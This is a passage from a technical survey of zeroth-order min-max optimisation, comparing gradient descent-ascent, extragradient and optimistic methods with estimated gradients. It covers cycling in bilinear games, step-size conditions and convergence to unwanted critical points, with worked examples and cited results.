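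In other problems the error does grow exponentially. Suppose gradient descent on −x²/2 starts exactly at the maximum, x = 0, where the gradient is zero. With exact gradients, it stays there. A forward difference gives −x − μ/2 instead of −x, which moves the point to about (μ/2)(eᵗ − 1) at time t. For μ = 10⁻⁶, the error is about 0.01 at time 10 and about 1 at time 14.5. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Efficiently avoiding saddle points with zero order methods*, point out that exact and approximate gradient descent can move apart in this way near stationary points. They shrink the radius μ at every step so that the approximate method has the same fixed points as gradient descent.

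Staying close to the first-order dynamics over a fixed time does not determine the method's long-run behavior. For fixed α and μ, the bound tends to infinity with T. To keep its noise term constant as T grows, α has to fall like e^(−2LT)/T, so the number of steps grows like T²e^(2LT).

### Shrinking steps and the limiting differential equation

If the steps shrink during the run, the differential equation also constrains the long-run behaviour. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, prove this for a broad family of methods. Their zeroth-order example evaluates f once per step, at a point displaced along a randomly chosen coordinate of x or y. At step n, with step size α_n and radius μ_n, the bias of the estimate is of order μ_n and its variance of order 1/μ_n². Their general theorem then requires α_n and μ_n to tend to zero, with

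- Σ α_n = ∞, so that the method can travel any distance,
- Σ α_n μ_n < ∞, so that the total effect of the bias is finite, and
- Σ α_n²/μ_n² < ∞, so that the noise still to come tends to zero.

The choice α_n = 1/n and μ_n = n^(−1/3) meets all these conditions. The third condition prevents the radius from shrinking too fast, because dividing by a small μ_n magnifies the noise of a one-point estimate. A two-point estimate with exact values does not have this problem, so Σ α_n² < ∞ is enough. The theorem also assumes that x and y are unconstrained, that f and its gradient are Lipschitz, and that V does not point outwards for all sufficiently large z, meaning ⟨V(z), z⟩ ≤ 0.

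Under these conditions, if the differential equation is restarted at the method's current point and both run for a further time T, the largest distance between them during that time tends to zero as the restart moves later in the run. This holds with probability 1 for every fixed T. It is consistent with the earlier bound, since e^(LT) stays fixed while the three error terms vanish. But because the differential equation is restarted for each window, the method may not stay near the trajectory that began at its original starting point.

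*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) uses the same kind of comparison for GDA with noisy gradients. In the framework of Hsieh and colleagues, simultaneous GDA, alternating GDA and extragradient methods all have the same limiting equation as the zeroth-order method. If the equation has an attractor, a set that draws in all nearby trajectories, all of these methods can converge to it, whether or not it contains a min-max solution. Their result that the iterates avoid unstable sets with probability 1 covers only the first-order methods. It assumes bounded noise, but the noise of the one-point estimate grows as μ_n shrinks.

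### Constant steps with exact and noisy values

Shrinking steps are slow, and with exact function values they are often unnecessary. Near a saddle point where both gradients vanish, the noise from random directions vanishes as well. Suppose f is strongly convex–concave, with constant τ on both sides, and let z\* be its saddle point. Then ⟨V(z), z − z\*⟩ ≤ −τ‖z − z\*‖² and ‖V(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z\*‖. For small μ it follows that

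E‖z′ − z\*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ατ + α²sL²) ‖z − z\*‖².

If α is below 2τ/(sL²), each step reduces the expected squared distance by at least a constant factor, which is called linear convergence. The same inequality with s = 1 holds for GDA. Ordinary minimisation shows the same pattern. For strongly convex functions, *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) gives a number of steps of order κd log(1/ε) with one random direction and κ log(1/ε) with gradients. Both depend on the accuracy ε in the same way, but estimating the gradient increases the number of steps by a factor of order d.

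With a fixed μ, the linear phase ends at a plateau. *A Derivative-Free Saddle-Search Algorithm with Linear Convergence Rate* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows this plateau clearly, although its algorithm looks for saddles of an energy surface rather than min-max solutions. In chemistry, such saddles are the transition states between stable configurations. The algorithm descends in most directions and ascends in a few, but it has to estimate the ascent directions from the surface's curvature, whereas in a min-max problem the division into x and y fixes them in advance.

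Du and colleagues prove that, with a constant step, the mean squared distance to the saddle decays linearly to a plateau of order μ⁴/α. The result assumes that the iterates stay near the saddle and that the estimated ascent directions are accurate. The fourth power arises because symmetric differences displace the saddle by a distance of order μ², and the error measure squares that distance. On a standard two-variable test surface, halving μ from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹¹ cut the plateau from 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ to 6.4 × 10⁻¹³, a factor of about 16. On a test function with 1,000 variables, the algorithm converged about as fast per iteration as a version with exact derivatives.

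*Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses GDA with coordinate-wise central differences and a constant step for min-max problems that change over time. Its bound also contains a term for the starting point that decays geometrically, along with terms for the errors that arise along the way.

If function values are noisy, some noise remains even at the saddle point. Let ν₀² be its mean square. The inequality for constant steps then gains the term α²ν₀², and the expected squared distance settles at or below

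αν₀²/(2τ − αsL²).

When both players have d variables and each value has an independent error of standard deviation σ, ν₀² is about 4d²σ²/(qμ²). In the game with 100 pairs, with α = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, the typical distance levels off at about 0.05 for μ = 0.1 and about 0.46 for μ = 0.01. The smaller radius does not help here because a quadratic game has no smoothing bias to reduce.

If f is convex–concave but not strongly so, Zeng and colleagues bound the suboptimality error of the averaged iterates. With x and y confined to balls of radius R, it is at most a constant times

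R²/(αN) + (1 + d/q)η²α + μη

after N steps, where η bounds the root-mean-square length of the gradients over the data. The terms again reflect the length of the run, the noise and the smoothing, but convexity and concavity remove the exponential factor. If q is proportional to d and μ is small enough, the bound has the same order as for GDA with gradients from randomly drawn data. Each step then takes on the order of d evaluations.

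In other settings, the lack of gradients changes the rate itself. *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games* (2025) studies games whose players update at different times. Its error bounds fall as 1/T for the first-order method and as 1/T^(1/3) for the zeroth-order one, up to logarithmic factors and the effect of delays. Here T is the number of time steps.

### Side-by-side runs

Liu and colleagues compared their zeroth-order method, ZO-Min-Max, with its first-order counterpart on two attacks on machine-learning systems. The first is the one-sided attack on image classifiers described earlier, with two classifiers and 40 images from two classes. The attacker estimates only the gradient in x. With q = 10, each estimate takes 11 evaluations of the objective, although Liu and colleagues give the total as 100 times the number of iterations. The stationarity measure for ZO-Min-Max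 fell at first and then levelled off above the first-order result. Its final attack was slightly weaker than the first-order one for every combination of classifier and image class.

In the second task, an attacker adds the same perturbation x to 15% of the training examples of a logistic regression model with parameters y. Neither gradient is available. The method ran for 50,000 iterations, with five directions per estimate and batches of 100 examples. That comes to 1,200 single-example evaluations per iteration, or 60 million per run. Averaged over ten runs, the attack reduced the model's test accuracy from 94% to below 70%, about as much as the first-order attack. With more than five directions, the stationarity measure came near the first-order level, but further iterations did not close the remaining gap.

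These comparisons show how close the methods are after equal numbers of iterations, not equal amounts of computation. A first-order iteration uses one gradient per player, while a zeroth-order iteration uses hundreds of function values.

Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026), in *From Cursed to Competitive*, make a more ambitious claim for ordinary minimisation. They treat zeroth-order gradient descent as gradient descent with a small perturbation, and prove that for strongly convex functions its average iterate converges at the same rate as gradient descent, with no factor of the dimension d. The dimension affects only the size of the neighbourhood that the method reaches. They tested this by training a small neural network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. With ten directions and between 12,577 and 201,217 parameters, the zeroth-order method took 0.99 to 1.05 times as many iterations as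 gradient descent. However, the target was loose, requiring only a loss within 20% of gradient descent's final loss.

Individual runs can also have large errors that the average iterate doesn't show. In the game with 100 pairs, the average follows GDA exactly even at α = 0.002, where the typical distance from the saddle point grows. The theorem assumes a fixed bound on the variance of the estimates, but this bound may depend on d. Farzin and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of evaluations may still depend on the dimension.

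In their test on a quadratic function of 1,000 variables, the zeroth-order method with one direction per step diverged at a step size of 10⁻⁴, while gradient descent is stable up to 0.01. The noise factor is about 1,000, so the guaranteed range for the zeroth-order method is below 10⁻⁵.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Constraints can keep gradient estimates noisy even when function values are exact. At a solution on the boundary of the allowed range, the gradient can be nonzero because the boundary blocks further descent. For example, when minimising x₁ + (x₂² + … + x_d²)/2 with x₁ ≥ 0, the solution is x = 0, where the gradient is the unit vector along x₁. For small μ, an estimate from one random unit direction u is approximately d·u₁u. Each of its entries for the other variables has mean zero and mean square d/(d + 2), which is close to 1 for large d. The projection returns x₁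 to 0 but leaves this noise in the other variables. With a constant step size they keep fluctuating, whereas differences along the coordinates would leave them at rest.

This may explain part of the gap in the image-classifier experiment, where Liu and colleagues used all the images in every evaluation, so there was no sampling noise. They bounded the allowed change to the images and required the weights on the classifiers' losses to be non-negative and sum to 1.

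For functions with kinks, a smaller μ brings the smoothed function closer to the original but also increases the factor e^(LT) in the tracking bound. For example, the smoothed version of |x| has gradient x/μ between −μ and μ, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant L is 1/μ. At μ = 0.01 and T = 1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰.

Jumps in the score are worse. If only one of two neighbouring docking controllers hits the berth, the difference in their scores comes mostly from the collision penalty and is a poor measure of the slope on either side. With μ = 0.01 and 99 parameters, that penalty, which is more than 10, adds more than 99,000 to the length of a one-direction estimate.

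A large μ can change which points attract the method. Suppose h contains a ripple cos(kx). Averaging over an interval of radius μ multiplies the ripple by sin(kμ)/(kμ). The ripple disappears at μ = π/k, which helps if it is an artefact of the simulator. For μ between π/k and 2π/k, the factor is negative, so the ripple's valleys become peaks. The average step then moves away from points that GDA would approach, and averaging over more directions does not correct this.

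## Cycling, and the steps that prevent it

Staying close to the first-order steps helps only if those steps lead to a solution. GDA fails to reach one even on a very simple function. Let x and y have d entries each, and let

f(x, y) = b xᵀy, with b > 0.

This function is bilinear, meaning linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. It has no curvature in either player's variables, so its interaction strength is infinite. Its only saddle point is x = y = 0. Bilinear terms are common because Lagrange multipliers, which penalize constraint violations, always enter the objective linearly.

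### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

The gradients are by in x and bx in y, so GDA moves in the direction V(z) = (−by, bx). This direction has length b‖z‖ and is perpendicular to z, because −b yᵀx + b xᵀy = 0. The differential equation dZ/dt = V(Z) therefore circles the saddle point at a constant distance. A GDA step of size η goes straight along the tangent instead, which leads out of the circle. By Pythagoras's theorem,

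‖z′‖² = (1 + η²b²) ‖z‖².

Every step increases the distance, whatever its size. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) uses the same picture of a tangent and a circle to explain why shrinking the steps doesn't help.

The zeroth-order version is worse. Suppose that function values are exact and that the solver estimates each player's gradient separately from q random unit directions. Forward differences then give exact slopes for any μ, since f is linear in each player's variables. The mean of the estimated direction V̂(z) is V(z), and its expected squared length is sb²‖z‖², where s = 1 + (d − 1)/q is the noise factor. The mean is still perpendicular to z, so

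E‖z′‖² = (1 + sη²b²) ‖z‖².

If d = 100 and q = 10, then s = 10.9. With ηb = 0.01 and a starting distance of 1, exact GDA is at a distance of 1.65 after 10,000 steps, while the zeroth-order method is at a root-mean-square distance of 232.

### Alternating steps stay on an orbit

For this function, the alternating form of GDA is

x′ = x − ηby and y′ = y + ηbx′.

Substituting these formulas shows that the quantity

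Q = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ηb xᵀy

is the same before and after the step. Since xᵀy is at most ‖z‖²/2 in size, Q lies between (1 − ηb/2)‖z‖² and (1 + ηb/2)‖z‖². If ηb < 2, both bounds are positive, so the iterates can neither escape to infinity nor approach the saddle point. For ηb = 0.01, the largest distance on the orbit is at most 0.5% greater than the smallest.

Bailey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any game xᵀAy, with step sizes below 2 divided by the largest singular value of A. They also show that the iterates keep returning close to where they started. Their explanation is that the differential equation conserves a form of energy, as a frictionless pendulum does, and that alternating updates are the leapfrog method physicists use to simulate such systems.

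The average of the iterates does converge. Adding up N updates of x gives

(y₀ + … + y_{N−1})/N = (x₀ − x_N)/(ηbN),

which shrinks like 1/N because x_N stays bounded. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) establishes a rate of this order for bilinear games over probability vectors, where projections complicate the argument.

Estimation noise destroys the orbit. With independent directions for the two half-steps, the same substitution gives

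E Q′ = Q + (s − 1)η²b² (‖y‖² + E‖x′‖²).

For small steps, Q therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + (s − 1)η²b² per step, compared with 1 + sη²b² for the squared distance in the simultaneous method. Alternation removes the growth that exact steps would cause, but that growth is only a small part of the total when s is large. In the example, the typical distance after 10,000 steps is still 141. Coordinate differences add no noise and, for this function, no bias, so the iterates stay on the exact orbit.

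### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, first takes a trial step and then uses the gradient found there to update the original point:

ẑ = z + ηV(z) and z′ = z + ηV(ẑ).

In the bilinear game, applying V twice gives −b²z, which points straight back at the saddle point. The update is therefore

z′ = (1 − η²b²)z + ηV(z).

Its two parts are perpendicular, so

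‖z′‖² = [(1 − η²b²)² + η²b²] ‖z‖² = (1 − η²b² + η⁴b⁴) ‖z‖².

The method converges if ηb < 1. Progress is fastest at ηb = 1/√2, where each step reduces the squared distance by a quarter.

*Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues, 2019) treats extragradient as an approximation to the implicit step z′ = z + ηV(z′), which uses the gradient at the point where the step ends. In the bilinear game, an implicit step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η²b², so it converges for every η. The endpoint is not known in advance, but extragradient's trial point is a good estimate of it. If V has Lipschitz constant L, the endpoints of the extragradient and implicit steps differ by at most η²L² times the length of the implicit step.

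Optimistic gradient descent-ascent gets a similar effect from a gradient that it has already computed. Its update is

z_{t+1} = z_t + 2ηV(z_t) − ηV(z_{t−1}).

The difference V(z_t) − V(z_{t−1}) serves as a forecast of how the gradient will change over the next step. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, recount an earlier proof that this method converges on bilinear functions. For b xᵀy with ηb below 1/2, solving the recurrence gives a long-run factor of

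[1 + √(1 − 4η²b²)]/2

for the squared distance. For small steps, this is about 1 − η²b², the same as for extragradient, but each step needs only one new gradient instead of two.

### A smaller update step

With estimated gradients, it helps to separate the two step sizes. Let η₁ be the size of the trial step and η₂ the size of the update:

ẑ = z + η₁V̂(z) and z′ = z + η₂V̂(ẑ),

with fresh, independent directions for the second estimate. The expected squared distance after the update follows from three facts:

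1. The trial point is z + η₁V(z) on average, and its expected squared distance from the saddle point is (1 + sη₁²b²)‖z‖².
2. The mean of the second estimate is V(ẑ), whose expected inner product with z is −η₁b²‖z‖². This is the pull towards the saddle point.
3. The expected squared length of the second estimate is sb² times the expected squared distance of the trial point.

Expanding ‖z + η₂V̂(ẑ)‖² and inserting these values gives

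E‖z′‖² = [1 − 2η₁η₂b² + η₂²sb²(1 + η₁²b²s)] ‖z‖².

For s = 1, the factor reduces to (1 − η₁η₂b²)² + η₂²b², which is the expression in Mishchenko and colleagues' convergence rate for bilinear games with exact gradients.

If the two steps are equal, the factor is

1 − (2 − s)η²b² + s²η⁴b⁴.

The factor can be below 1 only if s < 2, which means q > d − 1. An ordinary extragradient method therefore needs at least d random directions per estimate. Even then it barely converges, because ηb has to be below 0.05 when q = d = 100, and the best factor is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁶. Coordinate differences allow a factor of 3/4 with nearly the same number of function evaluations.

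A smaller update step removes the requirement. The pull is proportional to η₂, while the noise is proportional to η₂², so the pull wins if η₂ is small enough. The exact condition is

η₂ < 2η₁/[s(1 + sη₁²b²)],

and some η₂ meets it for any number of directions. Half this limit is the best choice for a given η₁. With η₁b = 1/√s, the factor is then 1 − 1/(2s²). Larger trial steps can improve this to 1 − 1/s² at most, and they require ever smaller updates. Mishchenko and colleagues observe the same asymmetry with exact gradients, where a huge trial step is possible if the update is small, but not the reverse.

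The table continues the example with s = 10.9. It shows the distance from the saddle point after 10,000 steps, starting from a distance of 1. For the estimated gradients, the distances are root-mean-square values.

| Method | Step size times b | Evaluations per estimated step | Exact gradients | Estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 0.01 | 21 | 1.65 | 232 |
| Alternating GDA | 0.01 | 22 | 1.00 | 141 |
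| Extragradient, equal steps | 0.01 | 42 | 0.61 | 86 |
| Extragradient, smaller update | 0.30 (trial), 0.014 (update) | 42 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻⁹ |

Convergence with few directions still takes many evaluations, because the number of steps grows like s². With d = 100 and one direction per estimate, reducing the expected squared distance by a factor of e takes about 20,000 steps of six evaluations each, or 120,000 evaluations. Coordinate differences with equal steps take about 1,400 evaluations for the same reduction.

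The optimistic method has the same trade-off. Its update amounts to an extragradient step that reuses the previous estimate for the trial point, which halves the number of evaluations per step. A similar calculation gives a factor of about 1 − (2 − s)η²b² for small steps, so it too needs s < 2 unless the update step is smaller than the trial step.

Reusing random directions can also help, but only in special cases. For gradients computed from random samples of data, Mishchenko and colleagues recommend using the same sample for the trial step and the update, so that the update approximates an implicit step for that sample. Their theory assumes that each sample on its own defines a well-behaved problem, such as a convex–concave one. Estimates that use independent directions for x and y do not have this property, and reusing the directions at the trial point gives exactly the same expected factor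 as drawing fresh ones. If x and y also share their directions, every sampled step is again perpendicular to z. With one shared direction and equal steps of ηb = 1/(√2 d), the factor becomes 1 − 1/(4d), and the number of steps grows like d instead of d². This improvement relies on the form b xᵀy and does not carry over to a general xᵀAy.

### Comparison with published conditions, and noisy values

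*Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) proposes the same remedy for unbiased gradient estimates with general noise. The noise's typical size can have a constant part and a part proportional to the distance from the solution. The paper states that constant steps converge at a geometric rate if the constant part is zero, as it is here with exact function values. Its general inequality is stricter than the direct calculation. For b xᵀy, it requires both η₂/η₁ and η₁b to be below 1/(4(s − 1)), while the direct calculation allows η₂/η₁ to be almost 2/s for small trial steps and sets no limit on η₁.

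When function values are noisy, the constant part is positive, and equal steps fail however small they are. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues show this for f = xy with noise of variance σ² in the gradient for x alone. The expected squared distance r then follows

r′ = (1 − η² + η⁴) r + (1 + η²)η²σ².

With a constant step η below 1, r settles at (1 + η²)σ²/(1 − η²), which is never less than σ². In a strongly convex–concave problem, smaller steps would bring this value down towards zero, but here the pull and the noise are both of order η², so they shrink together, and a decreasing step size does not help either.

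Their method converges if the two step sizes satisfy

Σ η₁η₂ = ∞, Σ η₂² < ∞ and Σ η₁²η₂ < ∞.

Equal trial and update steps cannot satisfy the first two conditions at once. In a simulation with Gaussian noise, the iterates kept cycling when both steps were 1/t^0.6, but converged with trial steps of 1/t^0.1 and update steps of 1/t^0.9. In bilinear games, a constant trial step and update steps proportional to 1/t make the mean squared distance from the solution fall like 1/t. For other convex–concave problems, the proven rate is 1/t^(1/3), provided the gradient grows at least in proportion to the distance from the solution. Zeroth-order estimates for b xᵀy are unbiased for every μ, so these results apply directly, and a large μ reduces the noise without adding bias. For other functions, the smoothing bias remains.

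### Guarantees for averages

Some zeroth-order methods for convex–concave problems have a guarantee for the average of the iterates instead of the last one. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Convex-Concave Minmax Problems* (Maheshwari, Chiu and colleagues, 2021) studies an optimistic method for objectives that are averages over n data points. The paper applies it to a classifier whose subjects react to it, as when loan applicants change their attributes to get a better credit score. The learner can observe these reactions but has no access to the rule behind them, so it cannot compute the gradient with respect to the classifier's parameters.

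The method goes through the data points in a new random order on each pass (random reshuffling) and uses one-point estimates along directions in the joint space of x and y. The analysis assumes a smooth convex–concave function on bounded ranges, without strong convexity or concavity. To bring the expected error below ε, the theorem requires a number of passes that grows at least like (d/ε)⁴, where d counts all the variables. One-point estimates are poorly suited to an optimistic step because the step's correction relies on the small difference between two successive gradients, while the noise in each estimate is proportional to the function value divided by μ.

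In simulations with ten features and 500 or 1,000 data points, reshuffling improved convergence. Zeroth-order GDA with reshuffling performed about as well without the optimistic correction as with it. Maheshwari and colleagues say more experiments are needed to distinguish the two methods.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Zeroth-Order Extra-Gradient Method For Black-Box Constrained Optimization*, consider the minimisation of a convex cost φ₀(x) under convex constraints φ_j(x) ≤ 0, where a simulator returns the values of all these functions. They turn this into a min-max problem with the function

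f(x, y) = φ₀(x) + Σ_j y_jφ_j(x),

in which the multipliers y_j ≥ 0 penalise violations. Their first algorithm is an extragradient method with equal steps and one fresh joint direction at each of the two points. If the variables range over a set of diameter D and gradients have length at most G, the error of the averaged iterate after K steps is at most

D²/(2ηK) + 108ηdG²,

plus terms of order 1/K that depend on the smoothing radii. The second term does not shrink with K, so η has to be of order 1/√(dK). Reaching accuracy ε then takes on the order of d/ε² evaluations. Zhou and colleagues' comparison credits the optimistic method of Maheshwari and colleagues with d⁴/ε² and a two-point estimate, which is better than the one-point theorem in that paper.

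This result covers an average over a bounded range, with steps that shrink as the planned run gets longer, so it doesn't contradict the need for q > d − 1 with equal steps. Zeng and colleagues' bound for averaged GDA has the same form, so the trial step doesn't improve the dependence on ε when the directions are random.

When function values are exact, the errors of coordinate differences vanish as μ goes to zero. The second algorithm of Zhou and colleagues uses these differences, so it can keep η at 1/(2L) and needs only on the order of d/ε evaluations. For d = 100, D = G = L = 1, ε = 0.01 and very small radii, the first algorithm needs about 3.5 billion evaluations and the second about 40,000. Both figures are worst-case bounds, and the second guarantee does not cover noisy function values.

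Both papers measure the error of a point (x, y) by f(x, y\*) − f(x\*, y), where (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point. In the game b xᵀy, where x\* = y\* = 0, this error is zero everywhere, so a method that cycles has the same error as one that has converged. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem for constrained optimisation by also bounding the objective value and the constraint violation of the averaged x.

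They tested their methods on a power-grid task, in which an operator reduces the loads of 100 users at the lowest cost while meeting a target for total load. Over 20 runs with two-point estimates, extragradient and GDA performed similarly. The task is an easy test for GDA because the users' costs are quadratic, and their curvature damps the rotation. *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that GDA often competes well with theoretically superior variants, except in some pathological cases.

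Coordinate differences converged within a few dozen iterations. Zhou and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that estimates and updates only a random block of coordinates at each step. The average number of evaluations depended on the block size and on the goal:

| Loads per block | Cost within 1% of optimum | Constraint violation down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,247 | 1,309 |
| 5 | 1,479 | 1,489 |
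| 100 | 1,459 | 4,325 |

Blocks of five loads came close to the best result on both goals, although the proven bound for blocks is weaker, of order d/ε².

### Beyond convex–concave functions

Farzin, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-Max Optimisation for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Functions Using a Random Zeroth-Order Extragradient Algorithm*, drop convexity and concavity. Since Bernasconi and colleagues rule out an efficient method for all such functions, some other structure has to take their place. The assumption here is that a solution z\* exists with

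⟨V(z), z − z\*⟩ ≤ (ρ/2) ‖V(z)‖² for every z,

where ρ is a constant below 1/(8L). This is the weak Minty condition. It allows the GDA direction to lead away from z\*, but only slightly. In a bilinear game the left side is zero, so the condition holds with ρ = 0.

The algorithm perturbs x and y together along Gaussian directions and draws new directions for the update step. Without constraints, the trial step is at most 1/L and the update step is at most half the trial step. For the objective b xᵀy, if the update step is exactly half the trial step, the algorithm converges in mean square only if s < 4. With joint Gaussian directions, this requires averaging over more than about a third as many directions as there are variables in x and y combined.

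The theorem does not cover this game, because it assumes that the variance of a single estimate is at most some σ² everywhere, and in an unbounded bilinear game the variance grows with the distance from the saddle point. Where the assumption holds, it takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations for the average squared gradient length over the run to fall below ε² plus a noise term. If each estimate averages t directions, the noise term is at least 12σ²/t, however small the steps are.

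The bound is informative only if the number of directions, t, exceeds 12(d + 1), where d counts all the variables. For small μ, the variance of one Gaussian estimate is d + 1 times the squared gradient length, so σ² is at least d + 1 times the largest squared gradient anywhere. Without enough directions, the noise term is larger than the squared gradient at any point, and the bound is trivially true. To reach an ε-stationary point of f, Farzin, Pun and colleagues let t grow like σ²/ε², which brings the total to order 1/ε⁴ evaluations, or 1/ε⁶ with constraints. Their iteration counts do not depend explicitly on the dimension, but the evaluation counts depend on it through σ².

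One experiment is a robust least-squares problem with 250 unknowns, in which an adversary shifts 150 measurements within a ball of radius 5. The zeroth-order method took 0.39 seconds on average to lower the objective to a preset target, compared with 0.21 seconds for GDA with true gradients and 24.6 seconds for direct search, which tries nearby points and keeps improvements. On a robust classification task with a neural network of 1,601 parameters, direct search reduced the error faster at first and ended slightly ahead on one of the two classes. That objective is strongly concave in y, which is more than the theory requires and makes the problem easier. Neither experiment includes zeroth-order GDA, so they do not show how much the trial step contributes.

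## Convergence to points that are not min-max solutions

Extragradient steps prevent cycling on bilinear functions, but unless f is convex in x and concave in y, a method can also converge to a point that is not a min-max solution. GDA stops only at critical points, where both gradients are zero, but y may be at a minimum of f there instead of the required maximum.

### Which critical points attract GDA

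Near a critical point z\*, the GDA direction V(z) is approximately J(z − z\*), where J is the Jacobian of V. The top row of J is (−f_xx, −f_xy) and the bottom row is (f_yx, f_yy), where f_xx, f_xy, f_yx and f_yy are the blocks of second derivatives of f.

A simultaneous GDA step of size α multiplies the deviation from z\* by I + αJ. Each eigenvalue λ of J therefore gives a factor 1 + αλ, with

|1 + αλ|² = 1 + 2α Re λ + α²|λ|².

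If the real part of λ is negative, this is below 1 for small enough α. So for small steps, a critical point is stable, meaning it attracts all nearby points, if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the point is unstable, and GDA moves away from it in at least one direction.

Daskalakis and Panageas prove that a local saddle point is stable for small steps if no eigenvalue of J has real part zero. This assumption always holds if f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite. Averaging J with its transpose cancels the coupling blocks −f_xy and f_yx, leaving only −f_xx and f_yy. The real parts of J's eigenvalues cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of that average, which is negative. The theorem needs its assumption because for the function xy, the eigenvalues are ±i and GDA spirals outwards.

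However, some stable points are not local saddle points. With one variable on each side, the second-order part of f at a critical point has the form (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y² from the two-variable example, except that a and c may now be negative. The eigenvalues of J add up to −(a + c), and their product is ac + b². The point is therefore stable if

a + c > 0 and ac + b² > 0.

A strict local saddle point has a > 0 and c > 0. But both conditions can also hold when a or c is negative, provided the other is larger in size and the coupling b is strong enough. What this means for robust design depends on which of the two is negative:

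- **x at a local maximum (a < 0).** Daskalakis and Panageas give the example f = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2. With y held at 0, any move of x away from 0 lowers f, so (0, 0) is not a saddle point. But the worst case for a given x is y = 0.6x, which gives F(x) = 0.055x². So x = 0 minimises the worst case, and the designer wants GDA to find it.
- **y at a local minimum (c < 0).** Here y is not even a local worst case, so the point is useless for robust design.

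*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) therefore uses a wider definition of a solution, in which f_yy must be negative definite and the worst-case function, with y restricted to a neighbourhood, must curve upwards in x. It calls such a point a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, after games in which one player commits before the other. Strict local saddle points and the first example above both meet this definition.

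Optimistic steps do not remove the unwanted points. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that every stable point of GDA is also stable for the optimistic method if α < 1/(2L), and that the optimistic method has additional ones. For f = x²/2 + 4xy + y²/2, GDA spirals away from (0, 0), but the optimistic method converges to it, where y minimizes f instead of maximizing it. However, in a test with ten variables and a known local saddle point at the origin, the optimistic method reached it from 87% of 10,000 random starts, compared with 79.3% for GDA.

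### A quartic with an unwanted attractor

Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, illustrate the problem with

f(x, y) = 2x² + 4xy + y² + (4/3)y³ − y⁴/4.

The gradient in x is 4x + 4y, so x = −y at every critical point. Substituting this into the gradient in y, which is 4x + 2y + 4y² − y³, gives

−y(y² − 4y + 2) = 0,

with solutions y = 0, y = 2 − √2 and y = 2 + √2. At all three points a = b = 4, while c = −(2 + 8y − 3y²).

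| Critical point | c | Eigenvalues of J | Stable? | y is at a local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | −1 ± 2.65i | Yes | minimum |
| (−0.59, 0.59) | −5.66 | 3.53 and −1.88 | No | minimum |
| (−3.41, 3.41) | 5.66 | −4.83 ± 3.91i | Yes | maximum |

Only (−3.41, 3.41) is a local saddle point. Akimoto calls the other two points local minima, but only (−0.59, 0.59) is one. At (0, 0), f has a minimum in each variable when the other is fixed, but it falls if x and y move in opposite directions, since f(−t, t) is about −t² for small t.

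GDA converges to (0, 0) because x returns to 0 faster than y moves away from it. Without the coupling, x would shrink at rate 4 and y would grow at rate 2. The coupling turns deviations in x into deviations in y and back, so in the long run a deviation changes at the average of the two rates, −1. With equal steps below 1/4, GDA converges to (0, 0) from any point close enough to it. Adolphs and colleagues simulated GDA with steps of 0.001 and Gaussian noise added to the gradient at every step, and it still converged to (0, 0).

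A few function values show that y = 0 is not a maximum, since f(0, 0.1) = 0.0113 and f(0, −0.1) = 0.0086 are both above f(0, 0) = 0. When y has many variables, the check requires searching for a direction in which f increases. Adolphs and colleagues modify GDA to use such directions. Whenever f curves upwards in y, their method adds a step along the direction of greatest upward curvature, and it treats downward curvature in x the same way. They prove that this prevents convergence to the unwanted points, but they do not prove that the method converges. The method also needs second derivatives, which a black-box solver would have to estimate.

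Akimoto tested a different method on the same function. At each step, it approximately solves each player's own optimisation problem and moves both variables a tenth of the way to the solutions. It reached the local saddle point from all 2,601 starting points. Akimoto conjectures that the other critical points do not attract this method, but has no proof.

Even the local saddle point is a poor solution to the robust problem. The function value there is 7.4, but if x stays at −3.41, the adversary can raise it to 40.8 by choosing y = −1.73. This is slightly worse than the worst case at x = 0, 39.3. The worst-case value F has a minimum of about 14.6 near x = −1.85, where two distant values of y are equally bad.

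### Larger steps for y

Let r = β/α be the ratio of the y-step to the x-step. In the two-variable case, the relevant eigenvalues now have sum −(a + rc) and product r(ac + b²). At (0, 0) in the quartic, the sum is 2r − 4. In the limit of small steps, the point is stable for r < 2 and unstable for r > 2. For finite steps, the threshold is 2/(1 + 4α) for simultaneous GDA and 2/(1 − 4α) for alternating GDA, or 1.92 and 2.08 when α = 0.01. Of the other two points, (−3.41, 3.41) stays stable and (−0.59, 0.59) stays unstable for every r.

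Fiez and Ratliff prove that this remedy works in general, under mild conditions on the second derivatives:

- A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is stable for all r above some finite r\*.
- A critical point that is stable at r = 1 but is not such an equilibrium becomes unstable for all r above some finite r₀.

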